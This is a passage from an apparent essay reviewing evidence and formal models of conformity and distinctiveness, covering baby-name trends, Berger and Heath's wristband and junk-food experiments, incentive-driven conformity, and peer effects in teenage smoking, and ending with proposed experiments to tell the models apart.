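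When calculating the average, the researchers weighted each name by the number of babies who received it, so a popular name pulls the average towards itself, just as a person's own choice does in the identity game. This makes a name with 4% of births look 4% closer to the average than it otherwise would, and a name with 0.1% of births only 0.1% closer. Few names are common enough for this to matter much, and an analyst could remove the effect by leaving each name out of the average it is compared with.

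Changes in who is having children are a bigger problem. Suppose parents in two communities choose only from their own traditional names, which sit around 0 on a scale in the first community and around 10 in the second. If the second community grows from 10% to 50% of births, the average moves from 1 to 5. The second community's names become five times as popular and their distance from the average falls from 9 to 5, while the first community's names become less popular and their distance rises from 1 to 5. Every name is more popular when it is closer to the average, although no parent has tried to be near it. Immigration could produce a pattern like this.

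Rare names may distort the comparison within each year. FastText can construct numbers for a name missing from its training text by using the strings of letters in it. These numbers are probably less reliable than those for a common name, and if the errors push rare names away from the average, they create a negative correlation that has nothing to do with taste. The comparison over time is less exposed to this problem because each name keeps the same numbers and only the average moves.

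The researchers also kept only names that appeared in at least 35 of the 141 years, which left 17,180 of 100,364. No name first recorded after 1986 could qualify, so the sample excludes many recently invented names, the ones most worth examining for signs of a wish to stand out.

### Why the most popular names became less common

As evidence that people want to be distinctive, Golman and colleagues cite the falling share of babies given the most popular names. Almost 4% of babies received the top name in 1900, compared with less than 1% in 2000. Parents looking for unusual names could have caused this, but so could immigration, weaker family naming traditions or a larger supply of names.

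A larger supply is enough even if parents choose at random. Let each of N parents copy the name of a random baby from the previous year, except for a small share μ (mu) who invent a new one. In the long run, the chance that two random babies have the same name is about

1/(1 + 2Nμ)

This is 4.8% with 10 new names a year and 2.4% with 20. Names become less concentrated when parents invent more of them or when there are more parents, even if no parent dislikes common names.

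A better test is whether a name's popularity affects its later growth. According to Neuroscience News' *What's in a Name?*, researchers found that names did worse as they became more common in the United States, France, Norway and the Netherlands. Random copying doesn't predict this, because it makes a common name as likely to gain share as to lose it, apart from a small loss to newly invented names. But the researchers also show that several mechanisms can produce the pattern, including a preference for novelty. Biblical names had an advantage at every level of popularity.

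Parents may also care about how fast a name is rising. Hopkin's *Heather Today, Gone Tomorrow* describes a study of French and American names in which those that rose quickly also fell quickly. Most expectant parents in the study avoided names that seemed faddish. The exact-match payoff leaves this out because it depends only on how many people share an identity now. It is the same for a name that reached 1% of births last year as for one that has been at 1% for decades.

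*From Karen to Katie* uses hurricanes as a natural experiment to avoid the problem of common causes, because the damage a storm does has nothing to do with parents' tastes in names. Discover quotes its finding that names beginning with K became about 9% more common after Hurricane Katrina. More damaging storms had larger effects up to a point, after which further damage made no difference. This is good evidence that hearing a sound makes parents more likely to use it, but it does little to show that they wish to fit in, because the sound came from a storm's name rather than from other parents' choices. Familiarity alone could therefore explain some of what looks like conformity in the birth records.

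### Matching on one trait and differing on another

In four studies reported in *Identifiable but Not Identical*, Chan, Berger and Van Boven (2012) found that people match their group on one attribute of a product and differ on another. For example, they might choose the brand their group prefers but in an unusual colour. People with a stronger need for uniqueness chose less popular options, but still from among those associated with their group.

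This supports the idea that one choice can satisfy both motives. It also suggests letting λ in the payoff differ between traits. In the version with several traits, λ is the same for each, so if all Ann's friends have the same brand and colour, she has no more reason to change the colour than the brand. To predict which one she changes, an analyst could use a small λ for brand and a large one for colour. As long as everyone has the same pair of weights, a well-mixed population would still have an exact potential, because gains add up across traits.

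Berger and Heath found further evidence that the kind of product matters. They repeated their pilot study with 201 Americans, offering a common, a less common and a rare option. In categories that people use to judge identity, such as music and hairstyles, 31% chose the rarest option, compared with 16% in other categories. When a choice was more visible to others, people tended towards the middle option, as one would expect if they wanted to avoid looking either conformist or odd.

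A later experiment in the same paper separates rarity from group membership. Each of 123 students and staff named a social group they liked, either one they belonged to or one quite different from them. They then learned how many of 100 people, including members of that group, preferred each option.

| Option | People choosing it | Of whom in the named group | Group's share of choosers |
|---|---|---|---|
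| **A** | 65 | 15 | 23% |
| **B** | 25 | 12 | 48% |
| **C** | 10 | 9 | 90% |

Option C is the rarest in both conditions, so people who simply liked rarity would choose it equally often in each. But participants chose it 31% of the time when the group was their own and 18% when it wasn't. In identity-related categories, people who had named their own group chose C more often than A (39% to 30%), although more of the group preferred A. They seem to have wanted the option that best identified the group, which fits the signalling account better than the exact-match game.

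### Abandoning a taste when others adopt it

Berger and Heath's *Who Drives Divergence?* (2008) reports a field experiment in Stanford dormitories. Research assistants sold yellow charity wristbands to 38 students in one dormitory and 38 in another across campus. A week later, they sold 36 more in a third dormitory, which was next to the first and had a reputation for housing geeks. The number of students wearing the wristband then fell by 32% in the first dormitory but only 6% in the distant one. Boredom doesn't explain the difference, since both groups had owned the wristbands for the same time.

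Crowding might explain the drop, as Berger and Heath acknowledge. Students in the first dormitory now saw more wristbands, so the exact-match game also predicts that some would stop wearing theirs. The comparison was also small and only just significant. A stronger test would be to sell the same number of wristbands to a neighbouring group that students in the first dormitory considered similar to themselves. A drop of the same size would point to crowding.

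Their next experiment varied whether others could see the choice. Undergraduates read an article saying that either undergraduates or graduate students ate the most junk food on campus, and then picked snacks. When others could see their choices, those who read about graduate students picked less junk food than those who read about undergraduates. In private, the article made no significant difference. If people had simply wanted to feel different from graduate students, they should have avoided junk food in private as well.

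These experiments used American participants, mostly students. *Culture and the Distinctiveness Motive* reports that the motive is no weaker in more collectivistic countries, but that people there associate distinctiveness more with social position and less with being different or separate. A payoff based on the number of matches could therefore underestimate how much they care about being distinctive.

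### Fitting in and standing out for money

People may also conform or differ because it benefits them. *Incentives for Conformity and Anticonformity* (Dvorak, Fischbacher and Schmelz, 2023) models a group of three in which an outside evaluator picks one person to reward or punish. Two people have already chosen option X, and the third, Bea, must choose X or Y. The evaluator rewards someone who chose the evaluator's preferred option, or punishes someone who chose the other one. If more than one person qualifies, or no one does, the evaluator picks at random.

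Bea doesn't care about X or Y, and thinks there is a 40% chance that the evaluator prefers Y.

| | Bea chooses X | Bea chooses Y |
|---|---|---|
| **Chance of being rewarded** | 33% | 40% |
| **Chance of being punished** | 33% | 60% |

Whenever the chance that the evaluator prefers Y is between one third and two thirds, she should stand out if there is a reward and fit in if there is a punishment. An observer could take her for a nonconformist in the first case and a conformist in the second, although she has no preference for standing out or fitting in.

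To test this, the researchers needed to know what people would have chosen without any influence. Asking the same question twice encourages people to repeat their first answer, so the researchers inferred the preference from two other choices. Someone who prefers X to Y and Y to Z should prefer X to Z. If that person sees two others choose Z and also chooses Z, that suggests conformity. People sometimes choose Z for other reasons too. They did so about 27% of the time when the other two people disagreed with each other, and the researchers used that rate as a baseline.

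Across two experiments with 871 participants, the threat of punishment increased conformity and the prospect of a reward reduced it. Anticonformity was rare on average, but in choices about facts and art, the researchers estimated that between 15% and 51% of participants in each reward treatment were anticonformists. Participants also conformed when no reward or punishment was available, so money can't fully explain their conformity. On factual questions, they may have thought the others knew better.

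*Social Influence in Prosocial Behavior*, by Goette and Tripodi, rules out that kind of learning. Participants knew what incentive a peer had to contribute to a good cause, but not what the peer did. They contributed more when they believed the incentive would make the peer contribute more, and the effect came from people who felt close to their peer. This supports the assumptions that people really wish to conform and that some people's choices matter more than others', though conformity may work differently for generosity than for style.

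### Why friends' choices are hard to interpret

An analyst might try to estimate the motives directly from a survey of friendships. The first difficulty is that friends resemble each other before they influence each other. Suppose half the pupils in a school prefer red and half prefer blue, and each friend has an 80% chance of sharing a pupil's preference. Even if all the pupils ignore what others wear, 80% of the friends of a pupil in red wear red, compared with 20% of the friends of a pupil in blue, which looks like strong conformity.

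Choosing similar friends can also hide a wish to stand out. If Ann makes friends with people who share her taste and then buys a slightly different jacket, she may still look more like them than like a stranger, which would lead the analyst to underestimate λ.

Data from before people meet can help separate selection from influence. Bjornsdottir et al. (2021) point out in *Parsing the mechanisms underlying ingroup facial resemblance* that if people join groups of similar others, or groups admit them for being similar, their earlier appearance should predict future membership. The same check works for clothes. Only resemblance that develops after people meet could result from influence, and even then they may have started using the same shops.

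The second difficulty is that several sets of motives can fit the same equilibrium. In the four-person game, the pattern (0, 1, 1, 2) is an equilibrium for any λ from 0.75 to 2.25, so observing it only narrows λ to that range. The same motives can also lead to several equilibria, so pupils at two schools may dress differently even if their preferences are identical.

Lambotte (2025), in *Heterogeneity in peer effects for binary outcomes*, studies a model that can avoid this ambiguity. Students decide whether to smoke without knowing exactly what their friends will do, and each has a private leaning that the others can't see. If y is the expected share of friends who smoke, then approximately

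a smoker's loss = (h/2)(1 − y)²

a non-smoker's loss = (l/2)y²

The numbers h and l are the strength of conformity for smokers and non-smokers. Lambotte derives a condition that guarantees a single equilibrium, which is roughly that conformity is not too strong compared with the variation in private leanings. The model then gives a definite probability for any set of choices.

A large class in which everyone observes everyone shows why this matters. Let smoking have no appeal on average, let private leanings follow a standard logistic distribution, and let h and l both equal c. The share who smoke must then satisfy

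y = 1/(1 + exp(−c(y − ½)))

If c is 4 or less, the only solution is for 50% of the class to smoke. If c is 6, the class can also settle at about 7% or 93%. An analyst who assumed a single equilibrium might conclude that a class where 93% smoke liked smoking much more than a class where 7% do, even though the two had the same preferences.

Most earlier studies assume that h and l are equal, so that smoking among non-smokers is as uncomfortable as not smoking among smokers. If they differ, the effect of friends depends on how many already smoke. As the share y of friends who smoke rises, smoking becomes more attractive at a rate of ly + h(1 − y), which is close to h when few friends smoke and close to l when most do. Lambotte uses data on secondary school students from 126 American schools and finds that treating h and l as equal gives misleading estimates for smoking.

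The difference also affects policy. Lambotte warns that publicising how few teenagers smoke could backfire if smokers don't care about being unusual. In these formulas, though, a lower y makes smoking less attractive whenever l is positive and h is positive or zero. The campaign would backfire among people who had believed that even fewer smoked, or if h were negative, meaning smokers enjoy being in a minority. With h = −1 and l = 4, learning that the share is 9% rather than 15% makes smoking slightly more attractive.

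Lambotte still assumes that friendships don't depend on students' unobserved leanings. If students who are inclined to smoke seek each other out, the estimates mix friendship choice with influence.

### Observations that would separate the models

Friends may make similar choices because they were already alike. An experimenter can rule this out by randomly assigning who observes whom. Participants could choose a profile colour that others see, without being paid for any particular choice. Paying them according to the identity-game payoff would show whether they can find better replies, but not whether they want to fit in or stand out.

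In the identity game, Ann responds to the people she observes, whereas on Berger and Heath's account she cares what the people who observe her will conclude. An experimenter could test which account fits her better by changing her audience while showing her the same profiles as before. If she changes colour when she learns who the new audience is, she is signalling. If she responds only to the profiles she sees, the identity game describes her better. Outside the laboratory, some of the audience may miss a covert signal. *Subtle Signals* (2012) reports that insiders' preference for subtle signals is stronger when consumption is public.

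Another test is whether switching stops when observation becomes mutual. Adding the missing links would also give people more neighbours, which can change their behaviour by itself. A test with six people can avoid this by arranging them in either two one-way rings of three or three mutual pairs, so that everyone observes exactly one person in both arrangements. They choose between two colours, one at a time and in random order.

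| Motives | Two one-way rings | Three mutual pairs |
|---|---|---|
| **Mixed, with λ above 1** | Never settle | Settle |
| **Only conformity** | Settle | Settle |
| **Fixed conformists and nonconformists** | A ring never settles if it has one or three nonconformists | A pair never settles if it has one of each |

Boredom would cause some switching in both arrangements, so the evidence would be the difference in how much people switched. If certain pairs kept switching, the experimenter could give those people new partners. Two fixed nonconformists would settle as soon as they were paired with each other.

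The models also make different predictions about how variety changes as a population grows. The table compares these predictions for an eightfold increase, assuming everyone observes everyone else and preferences stay the same.

| Model | Effect on variety |
|---|---|
| **Exact matches, by number** | Twice as many identities |
| **Exact matches, by share** | No change |
| **Preferred group size, as a share** | Same number of groups |
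| **Preferred distance from the average** | Same spread |
| **Random copying with a fixed rate of invention** | Chance that two people match falls to about an eighth |

Randomly assigning people to groups of 8 or 64 would be a better test than comparing names across countries of different sizes, because parents don't observe the whole country and countries differ in many other ways. With λ = 1.5 and a numbered scale, people who cared about the number of matches should spread over four or five identities in the small groups and eight or nine in the large ones.
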